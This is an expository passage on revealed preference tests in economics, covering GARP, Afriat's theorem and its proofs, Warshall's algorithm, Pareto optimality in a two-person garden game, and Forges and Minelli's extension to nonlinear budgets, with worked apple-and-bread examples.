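# Revealed preference tests for individuals, groups and games: GARP, nonlinear budgets and Pareto optimality

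## What a revealed preference test asks of data

In economics, revealed preference theory infers people's preferences from their choices. A revealed preference test takes a finite set of choices and the constraint on each one, and checks whether any stable preferences could have produced them all. The analyst need not ask people about their tastes or assume a formula for their preferences. Economists first developed these tests for one consumer with a fixed amount to spend. Later versions cover more complicated constraints, households that spend a common income, and players in a game. With several people, the hypothesis can be more demanding, for instance that no feasible alternative would help one member of the group without hurting another.

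Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework for analysing choice that contains several sharply different theories. The branch relevant here deals with finite data and the conditions under which a utility function can explain them.

### Observations, budgets and bundles

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves of bread. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, so (2, 4) stands for two apples and four loaves. The budget is the set of all bundles the shopper can afford. If an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, the bundle (2, 4) costs 2 + 8 = 10, and a shopper with 10 to spend could also have bought (4, 3), ten apples, or anything cheaper. An observation is a budget together with the bundle the shopper chose from it. When the data don't include income, analysts usually treat the amount spent as the amount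 available.

Now suppose the record covers two days. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each purchase costs 10. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 8 on Monday, so economists say that Monday's bundle is directly revealed preferred to Tuesday's, and strictly so because the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had money left over. But Monday's bundle would also have cost only 8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's bundle is strictly revealed preferred to Monday's. No single ranking can place each bundle strictly above the other.

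### Why more has to be better

The contradiction depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. A utility function gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles; the rule "apples times loaves" gives (2, 4) the number 8. A utility function rationalizes the data if every recorded choice has the highest utility in its budget, ties included. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out, a constant utility function then rationalizes any data whatever. A shopper who cares about nothing might buy (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday, or do anything else. The hypothesis needs some content before data can contradict it, and four properties of utility functions come up repeatedly:

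- A utility function is monotone if more of every good always means higher utility. Apples plus loaves is monotone.
- It is locally non-satiated if every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. Apples minus loaves qualifies, even though this shopper dislikes bread, because a sliver more apple always helps.
- It is concave if a mixture of two bundles has at least the same mixture of their utilities. The square root of apples plus the square root of loaves is concave: each further unit adds less than the one before.
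- It is quasiconcave if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Apples times loaves is quasiconcave without being concave, since (0, 0) and (2, 2) have utilities 0 and 4 while the bundle halfway between them has only 1.

Concavity depends on the numbers a utility function assigns to bundles, while quasiconcavity depends only on how it ranks them. For example, taking the square root of "apples times loaves" makes the function concave without changing how it ranks any bundles.

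Local non-satiation is enough to restore the contradiction. If Tuesday's bundle would have cost less on Monday than the shopper spent that day, the shopper could also have afforded a slightly different bundle that was better than Tuesday's. Monday's choice was at least as good as that bundle, and therefore strictly better than Tuesday's. De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, discuss a more direct approach, which is to require that strictly cheaper bundles be strictly worse.

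The hypothesis also requires the consumer's preference to stay the same across observations, as Polisson and Renou (2016) stress in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*. A shopper who came to like apples better on Monday night fails the test without having made a mistake. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable by comparing those of single people with those of people in couples.

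### From Samuelson to Varian

Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938 with the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a consumer who reveals a preference for one bundle over another should not elsewhere reveal the opposite. The shopper above breaks this rule. The weak axiom only compares bundles in pairs, so it can miss a cycle in which a consumer chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Houthakker observed in a 1950 paper that the existing versions of Samuelson's approach could not determine whether a utility function exists, except in the "unrealistic case of two commodities". The strong axiom solved this problem by ruling out cycles of any length.

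*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses a version of the weak axiom that allows ties, and considers data that satisfy this axiom but contain a longer cycle. A complete preference, meaning one that can compare any two bundles, fits such data, but no complete and transitive preference does. No utility function fits the data either, because a utility function ranks bundles by number, and such a ranking is always transitive.

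Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that an economist could observe a consumer's entire demand function, meaning the choice at every possible combination of prices and income. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe dropping this assumption as the next step. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper published in a journal in 1967, started with a finite list of purchases and found the exact condition under which a utility function can explain them. The condition slightly relaxes the strong axiom. Erwin Diewert simplified the result in 1973 and tied it to linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

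Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, then made the theorem practical to use by providing a fast procedure for checking its condition, which he named the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Data satisfy GARP if no chain of revealed preferences leads from A to B while B is strictly directly revealed preferred to A. The word "strictly" distinguishes GARP from the strong axiom. Suppose apples and loaves both cost 1, and a shopper with 6 to spend buys 2 apples and 4 loaves one week, then 4 apples and 2 loaves the next. The strong axiom rules this out because each bundle was affordable when the shopper chose the other. GARP allows it, which is sensible because a shopper who values apples and loaves equally would be indifferent between the two bundles.

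### Some utilities, or the agent's own

When data pass the test, the analyst is, in Polisson and Renou's words, "unable to reject" the hypothesis that the consumer has consistently chosen a preferred option. A pass does not establish what the consumer wants. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, likewise read a pass as showing that at least one utility function describes the data, and add that many kinds of preferences usually do.

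Several utility functions can rationalize the same observation and still predict different choices at other prices. Suppose apples and loaves of bread each cost 1, and a shopper with 6 to spend buys three of each. This choice maximizes the product of the two quantities. It also maximizes the smaller of the two, which is the utility of someone who only eats apples with bread, and their sum, though every other way of spending the 6 gives the same sum. If the price of a loaf then rises to 2, a shopper who maximizes the product buys three apples and one and a half loaves, one who maximizes the smaller quantity buys two of each, and one who maximizes the sum buys six apples and no bread.

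More observations narrow the range of preferences that fit the data. Crawford and De Rock explain how to bound an indifference curve, which joins bundles of equal utility, from above and below, with bounds that tighten as data accumulate. The bounds do not usually close on one utility function, though. De Pascale and Pegon caution that the word "revealed" suggests too much, because the theorem establishes only that a utility function exists, and the data do not single one out. The same caution applies to inverse reinforcement learning, the engineering term for inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that a maximizer's true utility satisfies the test's inequalities, but that the utility an analyst reconstructs from them is one of many and gives only an ordering. Some features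 of taste stay hidden however much data there is. Where an indifference curve bulges away from the origin, a consumer facing ordinary prices never chooses a point on the bulge. Samuelson described such points as "shrouded in eternal darkness", a phrase that Polisson and Renou took for their title.

Failing the test is more conclusive than passing it in one respect, because if the data are accurate, a failure rules out every utility function of the stated kind. But the consumer may not have been maximizing anything, tastes may have changed, or the real constraint may have differed from the recorded one, and the failure alone does not show which.

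### Several agents

A group whose members each have a utility function need not behave like a single consumer. Crawford and De Rock point out that a joint decision need not follow any transitive ranking. The members' combined purchases may still happen to satisfy GARP. A "social" utility function then exists, but it has no connection with the members' own preferences and supports no conclusion about their welfare. An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about welfare has to start from the individuals.

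Ana and Ben share a garden. Ana works in it for a hours a week and Ben for b hours. Both enjoy the result of all the work, and each tires of their own share at a growing rate:

Ana's utility = 2(a + b) − a²

Ben's utility = 2(a + b) − b²

Every hour that Ana works raises Ben's utility by 2. Such an effect of one agent's action on another's utility is called an externality. When Ana decides alone, she compares her marginal benefit from work, 2, with her marginal disutility, 2a, and stops after one hour, when the two are equal. Ben does the same. The result is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only their own hours, but both would be better off if each worked two hours.

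| Outcome | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Social optimum | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Optimum with weights 2 (Ana) and 1 (Ben) | 1.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 0 | 6.75 |

An outcome is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no feasible alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto optimal. Two hours each is Pareto optimal and also socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the unweighted sum of the two utilities. The outcome in the last row maximizes a weighted sum, with Pareto weights of 2 on Ana's utility and 1 on Ben's. It is also Pareto optimal, even though Ben works three hours and is worse off than in the equilibrium.

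Social optimality is a special case of Pareto optimality but, unlike Pareto optimality, it depends on the units of utility. Doubling all of Ana's utility numbers does not change her preferences, but it makes the last row of the table the social optimum. An analyst who knows only how Ana and Ben rank outcomes cannot choose between the two scales.

Economists have tested whether households behave efficiently and whether they play Nash equilibria. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024) combines the two ideas by assuming that agents play Nash equilibria and testing whether utility functions exist under which that play is also socially optimal. The analyst needs to observe only actions, such as bids in an advertising auction or the power levels that wireless devices select.

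Utilities that fit the data may not be the agents' own, and the difference can be greater here than for a lone shopper. Suppose a visitor to the garden learns only that Ana and Ben work one hour each. Those hours fit the utilities above, under which both could do better. They fit equally well if Ana's utility is 2a − a² and Ben's is 2b − b², so that neither gets anything from the other's work and one hour each is both the equilibrium and the social optimum. The visitor can therefore truthfully report that utilities exist under which the arrangement is ideal, even though Ana and Ben would both prefer a different one.

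### The steps of a test

Tests for one consumer, a household and a game work in much the same way. The example of the shopper on Monday and Tuesday is enough to illustrate it.

1. Record the constraints along with the choices. Here that means two price lists, spending of 10 on each day, and the bundles (2, 4) and (4, 2). An error at this point spoils everything later, because all the comparisons rest on what the shopper could have bought instead.
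2. State the hypothesis: one locally non-satiated utility function, the same on both days. For a household it might be Pareto optimality under some set of weights, and for a game, Nash equilibrium.
3. Derive the comparisons that the hypothesis implies. Monday's bundle must be strictly better than Tuesday's, and Tuesday's strictly better than Monday's.
4. Look for a contradiction among them. With two observations it is visible at a glance; with fifty the analyst needs an algorithm.
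5. Grade a failure. On each day the shopper spent 10 when 8 would have bought the other bundle, so shrinking both budgets by a fifth removes the conflict. A shopper who had wasted a hundredth of the budget would also fail, and few economists would treat the two cases alike.
6. Ask how easily a pass came. Had prices stayed fixed while the shopper's spending rose from 10 to 20, every possible pair of purchases would have passed, since Tuesday's bundle would always have been out of reach on Monday. Economists call the probability that a test rejects behaviour which does not follow the hypothesis its power, and in this case the power is zero.

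## Testing one consumer with linear budgets

A revealed preference test for one consumer facing ordinary prices requires only arithmetic on a table of costs. In each observation t, from 1 to T, the consumer faces prices pₜ and chooses bundle xₜ. The cost of bundle xₛ at prices pₜ, written pₜ·xₛ, is the sum of each quantity in xₛ times its price in pₜ. The table has a row for each set of prices and a column for each bundle, so its diagonal shows what the consumer actually spent.

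A shopper buys 1 apple and 2 loaves when an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, then 2 apples and 1 loaf when the prices are swapped. These purchases are half the size of the Monday and Tuesday ones. They reappear in later sections as "the two-observation data set".

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |

If an entry is no larger than the diagonal entry in its row, the bundle chosen in that row is directly revealed preferred to the column's bundle. The preference is strict if the entry is smaller. Here both off-diagonal entries are smaller than their row's diagonal entry, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other and the data fail the test, as the Monday and Tuesday purchases did.

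Another shopper faces the same two price lists but buys (4, 1) at the first and (1, 2) at the second.

| | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 6 | 5 |
| Prices (2, 1) | 9 | 4 |

The first row shows a strict preference for (4, 1) over (1, 2). In the second row, (4, 1) would have cost 9 and the shopper spent only 4, so that choice doesn't reveal a preference for (1, 2) over (4, 1), and the data pass.

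### Chains of preferences

Dziewulski and colleagues cite a result, going back to Rose in 1958, that with only two goods, any data that violate GARP contain two observations that conflict directly, so checking pairs of observations is enough. With three goods, it is not always enough. Suppose a shopper buys an apple and a cheese on the first day, an apple and a loaf on the second, and a loaf and a cheese on the third. The prices of an apple, a loaf and a cheese are (1, 2, 3) on the first day, (3, 1, 2) on the second and (2, 3, 1) on the third.

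| | Cost of apple + cheese | Cost of apple + loaf | Cost of loaf + cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 prices | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Day 2 prices | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Day 3 prices | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The shopper spends 4 every day. No two days contradict each other. For example, the day 2 bundle cost less than 4 on day 1, but the day 1 bundle cost more than 4 on day 2. The three days together are contradictory, because the first bundle is strictly preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

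Checking for such cycles one at a time is impractical with more than a few observations. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives a formula for the number of possible cycles, which is 5 for three observations and 1,112,073 for ten. The standard shortcut is to compute the transitive closure of the direct preferences, which is a list of every pair of bundles connected by a chain. Warshall's algorithm does this by taking each observation r in turn and recording a chain from s to t whenever there are chains from s to r and from r to t.

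In the example, the direct preferences run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Using day 1 as the intermediate link, the algorithm adds a chain from 3 to 2. Using day 2, it adds one from 1 to 3, and using day 3, one from 2 to 1. Finally, it looks for a strict reversal, which is a pair where a chain leads from s to t although xₜ is strictly directly revealed preferred to xₛ. The data violate GARP because a chain leads from the second bundle to the first, but on day 1 the shopper spent 4 on the first bundle when the second cost 3.

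The algorithm checks every pair of observations once for each possible intermediate observation, so with T observations it takes about T³ steps. Ten observations take about 1,000 steps and fifty take about 125,000, which a computer completes almost instantly.

Crawford and Tian prove that, if the number of observations is fixed and prices keep varying across goods, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. Adding goods therefore does not make the test harder to pass, even though it makes more kinds of cycle possible.

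### Afriat's theorem

GARP is easy to check, but it is a condition on costs, and the original question was about utility. Afriat's theorem connects the two. For any finite set of observations with positive prices, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
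4. Some continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalizes the data.

The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. The number uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the rate at which a little more money to spend would add utility in observation t. The expression pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ in that observation. Each inequality allows xₛ to be better than xₜ by at most this extra cost, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. If xₛ would have been cheaper, this bound is negative, so xₛ must be worse than xₜ by at least the converted saving.

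*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* explains the inequalities using a smooth, concave utility function, the case where their origin is clearest. A consumer who buys some of every good spends until the last unit of money adds the same utility, λₜ, whichever good it buys. The marginal utility of each good is then λₜ times its price. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so moving from xₜ to xₛ raises utility by at most λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

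For the shopper who passes, u = (1, 0) and λ = (1, 1) solve the inequalities. At the first prices, the bundle (1, 2) would have cost 1 less, so the first inequality is 0 − 1 ≤ −1. At the second prices, the bundle (4, 1) would have cost 5 more, so the second is 1 − 0 ≤ 5. For the two-observation data set, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both multipliers are positive.

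Without the multipliers, a change in currency could make the inequalities fail even if the shopper's real choices stayed the same. Suppose a currency reform had multiplied the passing shopper's first-day prices and spending by ten. At those prices, (1, 2) would cost 10 less than the first day's bundle, instead of 1 less. With both multipliers fixed at 1, the two inequalities would require u₁ to exceed u₂ by at least 10 and by at most 5. Setting λ₁ to a tenth solves the problem, because a unit of the new money buys a tenth as much.

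### Proving the easy directions

The fourth statement implies the first because a monotone function is locally non-satiated. Adding a small amount of every good always gives a better bundle nearby.

To see that the first statement implies the second, suppose a locally non-satiated utility function U rationalizes the data. Whenever the consumer chose xₜ but could have afforded xₛ, U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ). If xₛ would have left money over, the consumer could also have afforded something slightly better than xₛ, so U(xₜ) > U(xₛ). Now suppose a chain of revealed preferences leads from A to B, and B is strictly directly revealed preferred to A. Utility never rises along the chain, so U(A) ≥ U(B), but the strict preference gives U(B) > U(A). This is a contradiction, so no such chain exists.

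This argument depends on the consumer being able to buy goods in small amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of someone who can buy only whole units, and who buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Each purchase costs 3 and the alternative costs 2, so the data violate GARP. But with 3 to spend, this consumer can buy only one item, and someone who cares only about the total number of items would be happy with either, because the money saved by choosing the cheaper one can't buy anything else. They add that GARP is again necessary if the consumer can also spend money on at least one divisible good, even one that the analyst doesn't observe.

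To get from the third statement to the fourth, take any solution of the Afriat inequalities and define

U(x) = the smallest of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all observations t.

Each expression is linear and rises with every quantity, so U, the smallest of them, is continuous, monotone and concave. At a chosen bundle xₜ, expression t equals uₜ, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other expression is smaller, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. If the consumer could have afforded x in observation t, then pₜ·(x − xₜ) ≤ 0, so expression t is at most uₜ at x. U(x) is therefore also at most uₜ, which means that no affordable bundle gives more utility than the chosen one.

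For the shopper who passes, with x for apples and y for loaves, the formula gives

U(x, y) = min{1 + (x + 2y − 6), 2x + y − 4}.

The chosen bundles (4, 1) and (1, 2) have utilities 1 and 0. The first budget allows x + 2y ≤ 6, so no bundle in it has utility above 1, and the second allows 2x + y ≤ 4, so none in it has utility above 0.

### From GARP to the numbers

The hard part is showing that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) starts from the case without ties, where no bundle costs exactly what the consumer spent on a different one. The proof adds one observation at a time.

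First, some observation must have a chosen bundle that is not revealed preferred to any other. Otherwise, each bundle would be strictly preferred to another, and with finitely many observations, following these preferences would eventually lead back to an earlier bundle, forming a loop that violates GARP. Call this observation n, and suppose the inequalities for the remaining observations already have a solution. Each of those observations puts an upper bound on uₙ, so any uₙ below all the bounds satisfies them. The remaining inequalities, uⱼ ≤ uₙ + λₙ pₙ·(xⱼ − xₙ) for every other j, limit how far uⱼ can exceed uₙ. Since every other bundle would have cost more than xₙ at prices pₙ, a large enough λₙ satisfies them all.

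For the shopper who passes, the bundle to set aside is (1, 2). Setting u₁ = 1 and λ₁ = 1 for (4, 1) caps u₂ at 1 − 1 = 0, so we can take u₂ = 0. The last inequality, 1 ≤ 0 + 5λ₂, then holds for any λ₂ ≥ 1/5, including the λ₂ = 1 used above.

This method fails when there is a tie, meaning that xⱼ would have cost exactly what the consumer spent on xₙ. The inequality then becomes uⱼ ≤ uₙ, and no choice of λₙ affects it. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's own proof was correct for data without ties, and that Diewert and Varian gave correct but complicated proofs for the general case. They instead tighten the smaller problem before solving it. Wherever xⱼ ties with xₙ, they also apply to xⱼ every cap that an earlier observation will put on xₙ. Setting uₙ equal to its lowest cap then guarantees uⱼ ≤ uₙ. The tightened problem still satisfies GARP, because any cycle in it becomes a cycle in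 the original data when routed through xₙ.

Dziewulski and colleagues get the numbers from an explicit formula instead. They sort the bundles into levels. The top level holds the bundles to which no other bundle is indirectly revealed preferred, except where the preference runs both ways. They then work down the levels, giving every bundle on a level the same utility number. For each new level, they choose a low enough utility number and then large enough multipliers to satisfy the inequalities with the levels above. For the shopper who passes, the formula gives u = (0, −1) and λ = (1, 1), which is the earlier solution with 1 subtracted from both utilities.

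The other proof by Fostel and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting from inequalities that have no solution. By the duality theorem of linear programming, some weighted sum of these inequalities is a contradiction, like the 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂) above. Fostel and colleagues show that the inequalities in that sum always contain a cycle that violates GARP. Data that satisfy GARP therefore give inequalities with a solution.

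### Why linear budgets cannot refute concavity

The first statement in Afriat's theorem requires only local non-satiation, and the fourth also requires continuity, monotonicity and concavity, but the two are equivalent. So if any locally non-satiated utility function fits the data, a concave one fits too, and no finite set of choices from linear budgets can test concavity separately from local non-satiation.

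Purchases from linear budgets can hide a taste that is far from concave. Suppose a shopper's utility is apples squared plus loaves squared. This shopper dislikes variety, since four apples or four loaves give 16, while two of each give only 8. At any prices, the shopper spends everything on whichever good is cheaper. A shopper whose utility is apples plus loaves, which is concave, does the same. When the prices are equal, the second shopper doesn't care how the money is split, so whatever the first shopper buys is also a best choice for the second. Purchases at ordinary prices therefore can't show that the first shopper dislikes mixing. Offering only a choice between four apples and two of each would settle it, but that is not a linear budget. Some of the nonlinear budgets in the next section can also expose such tastes.

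Straight budget lines explain why purchases never reveal a dislike of variety, but they only partly explain concavity, which also depends on the utility numbers. Polisson and Renou attribute the rest to the analyst's freedom to choose those numbers. Their example has three purchases: (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). Suppose the consumer ranks them in that order, best first, and an analyst gives them utilities of 3, 1 and 0. No concave function with those values fits the data. The bundle (3, 1) is halfway between the best and the worst, so a concave function would give it at least 1.5. But it costs 8 at prices (2, 2), which is what the consumer spent on the second bundle, so its utility can be at most 1.

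The analyst can keep the ranking and change the spacing between the utilities. Polisson and Renou use utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0, with multipliers 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and these satisfy all the Afriat inequalities. With finitely many bundles, moving the upper utilities close enough together always works. The analyst can't change the spacing freely in expected utility theory, which covers choices between gambles, because preferences there fix the utility numbers up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Polisson and Renou point out that concavity is then a real restriction and amounts to risk aversion.

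The theorem also depends on the data being finite, because infinitely many observations can satisfy GARP without any concave utility function fitting them. De Pascale and Pegon extend the theorem to infinite data and obtain a quasiconcave utility function. They also weaken GARP, ruling out only cycles in which every preference is strict. Someone who buys (3, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (1, 3) at prices (1, 2) violates GARP but not the weaker axiom, because both bundles cost 4 at the first prices, so the first choice reveals no strict preference. Their utility function gives strictly cheaper bundles lower utility than the chosen one, but it may give another bundle of equal cost higher utility.

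Other properties of utility, such as smoothness, can be refuted even by a finite record. Suppose a shopper buys two apples and two loaves at prices (1, 2), and the same again at prices (2, 1). These choices satisfy GARP, but a smooth indifference curve has only one slope at that bundle, which cannot match both price ratios. Any utility function that fits the choices must therefore have a kink there, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain. Strict concavity can also be refuted. It implies a single best bundle in each budget, so two different choices from the same budget rule it out.

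### Many utilities and what they share

The function built from the Afriat inequalities rationalizes the consumer's choices, but it is not an estimate of their tastes. The function for the shopper who passes looks odd as a description of anyone's tastes. At prices (1, 2) with 6 to spend, it gives a utility of 1 to every bundle that uses the whole budget and contains at least 4/3 apples. The shopper chose (4, 1), which is only one of these bundles, so the function would have been little help in predicting that choice.

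Other solutions of the same inequalities can rank bundles differently. If λ stays at (1, 1) and the utilities change from (1, 0) to (5, 0), the inequalities still hold, and the function becomes min{x + 2y − 1, 2x + y − 4}. The original function assigns 3 to the bundle (2, 3) and 1 to (4, 1), while the new one assigns them 3 and 5. Both functions fit every purchase, so the data don't determine which of the two bundles this shopper would prefer.

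Fostel and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each chosen bundle was unaffordable in every other observation. The analyst can then solve the inequalities with the chosen bundles ranked in any order. When an engineer needs a single utility function, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* suggests conventions such as taking a point at the centre of the set of solutions. That choice is reasonable, but the consumer's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the centre to other solutions.

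The data establish whatever holds for every utility function that fits them. Varian used this idea to recover bounds on preferences and to forecast demand. For the shopper who passes, (4, 1) is better than any bundle that would have cost less than 6 at prices (1, 2). It is also better than (0, 4), which would have cost 8 at those prices, so the shopper could not afford it when choosing (4, 1). This follows because the shopper preferred (4, 1) to (1, 2), and chose (1, 2) at prices (2, 1) when (0, 4) would have cost the same.

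Monotonicity makes (5, 2) better than (4, 1). An analyst who also assumes quasiconcavity can rank mixtures of bundles. For example, the bundle halfway between (4, 1) and (1, 2) must be at least as good as (1, 2). Choices from linear budgets can't contradict quasiconcavity, so the extra precision comes from the analyst's assumption and not from the shopper's choices. A region that includes (2, 3) separates the bundles that must be better than (4, 1) from those that must be worse. The indifference curve through (4, 1) can run anywhere in that region that is consistent with the assumptions.

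To forecast purchases at new prices and a new income, the analyst likewise finds those that would keep the enlarged data consistent with GARP. Suppose both goods now cost 1 and the shopper has 5 to spend. A purchase of 4.5 apples and half a loaf would have cost 5.5 at the old prices (1, 2), when the shopper spent 6 on (4, 1), so (4, 1) is strictly preferred to it. But (4, 1) is also affordable at the new prices, so choosing 4.5 apples and half a loaf would reveal the opposite preference and violate GARP. The same argument excludes every purchase with less than one loaf, so the forecast is between 0 and 4 apples.

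If the analyst also has a record of the shopper spending 6 on (1, 4) at prices (2, 1), the same reasoning implies that the shopper will buy at least one apple. The forecast then narrows to between 1 and 4 apples.

How much an old purchase helps depends on its cost at the new prices. If the shopper in this example had only 4 to spend, they could not afford (4, 1), so that purchase would exclude nothing. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008) addresses this by combining revealed preference with estimated Engel curves, which describe how purchases change with income when prices stay fixed. With a curve for each old set of prices, an analyst can find the bundle that would exactly exhaust the new budget and compare against that instead. The bounds get tighter, but they now depend on estimated purchases as well as observed ones.

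### Checking GARP or solving the inequalities

Since GARP and the Afriat inequalities are equivalent, an analyst can test either. Testing the inequalities is a linear programming problem with 2T unknowns. Fifty observations give 100 unknowns and 2,450 inequalities, one for each ordered pair of observations. Linear programming solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so the analyst can require each λₜ to be at least 1 instead of strictly positive. This doesn't change the test result, because multiplying all the utilities and multipliers in a solution by the same positive number gives another solution.

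In 2003, Fostel and colleagues called this route computationally burdensome. Their inductive proof is also an algorithm that checks GARP and produces the utilities and multipliers in about T³ steps, or T² when the data contain no ties. Filling in the table of costs takes another T² steps for each good. For a few dozen shopping trips, the difference in speed hardly matters on a modern computer.

The better reason to choose one method over the other is what the analyst wants to do afterwards. Checking GARP identifies the purchases that conflict, so the analyst can look for a misrecorded price, for example. Linear programming gives the numbers needed to write down a utility function, and it easily accommodates extra linear conditions. The analyst can also loosen the inequalities to see how much slack a failing data set would need, which is one way to measure how severe the failure is.

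Rounding errors can make either method give the wrong result when costs tie, as they did for the shopper who bought (2, 4) one week and (4, 2) the next at equal prices. That shopper passes, but if the prices are decimals and the computer calculates one of two equal costs as a trillionth smaller than the other, a GARP check will find a strict preference that doesn't exist. Recording prices in whole pennies and quantities in whole units avoids the problem.

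## Testing choices from nonlinear budgets

Under a linear budget, each good has a single price and money is the only limit on what a consumer can buy. Real budgets often fail to meet one of these conditions. Shops ration goods during shortages and give discounts on large purchases. A worker choosing between free time and income keeps less of each extra euro after moving into a higher tax bracket. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2014), in *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets*, add the examples of people who borrow and save at different interest rates, and players in games, whose options depend on what the others do. Physical limits can also act as budgets. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, the consumer is a radar that adapts its signals while tracking a target. Its budget comes from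 the error statistics of its tracking and can be nonlinear.

### Writing a constraint as a function

An analyst can describe any of these budgets with a constraint function g, which gives each bundle a number. The bundle is feasible if the number is zero or negative, and it lies on the frontier of the budget if the number is exactly zero. For an ordinary budget, g is the cost of the bundle minus the money available. A shopper with 34 to spend on x apples at 5 each and y loaves at 3 each has the constraint function

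g(x, y) = 5x + 3y − 34.

Now suppose the shop sells each customer at most 7 loaves. A feasible bundle has to respect both limits, so the analyst takes whichever excess is larger:

g(x, y) = max{5x + 3y − 34, y − 7}.

This function is zero or negative only when both of its parts are. The same method combines any number of known constraints into one, and in models with several agents, each agent can have its own function.

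A quantity discount leads to a minimum instead. If apples cost 1 each, and loaves cost 2 each for the first two and 1 each after that, then y loaves cost the smaller of 2y and y + 2. For a shopper with 10 to spend on x apples and y loaves, g(x, y) = x + min{2y, y + 2} − 10.

### Forges and Minelli's theorem

Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, a working paper published in a journal in 2009, extended Afriat's theorem to budgets like these. They assume that the analyst knows the constraint function gₜ for each observation t, and that it meets three conditions:

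- It is continuous, so a small change in a bundle never makes the number jump.
- It is increasing, so a bundle with more of every good gets a higher number.
- It equals zero at the chosen bundle, so the consumer chose from the frontier.

A choice xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if gₜ(xₛ) ≤ 0, and strictly so if gₜ(xₛ) < 0. With these definitions, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some continuous and locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the data.
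2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ gₜ(xₛ) for every pair of observations s and t.

Setting gₜ(x) = pₜ·(x − xₜ) gives the original Afriat inequalities. The inequalities for nonlinear budgets are still linear in the unknowns, so a linear programming solver can check them just as easily.

Most of the proof carries over from linear budgets. If a bundle was strictly inside the budget, continuity means nearby bundles were feasible too, so local non-satiation rules out cycles. The step from GARP to the numbers uses only a table with a row for each constraint and a column for each choice. The entries don't have to come from prices for Fostel and colleagues' argument to work, so Forges and Minelli fill the table with the values gₜ(xₛ).

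They observe that any table with the right signs would produce suitable numbers. The advantage of using the constraint functions is that they also give a utility for every bundle, including those nobody chose:

U(x) = the smallest of uₜ + λₜ gₜ(x) over all observations t.

This function rationalizes the data for the same reason as its linear counterpart. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ, and any bundle x feasible in observation t has gₜ(x) ≤ 0, so U(x) is at most uₜ.

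However, U need not be concave, because its expressions are no longer linear and each has the shape of its constraint function. A quota puts a maximum inside the formula, which can make U non-concave, while a quantity discount puts in a minimum, which keeps U concave.

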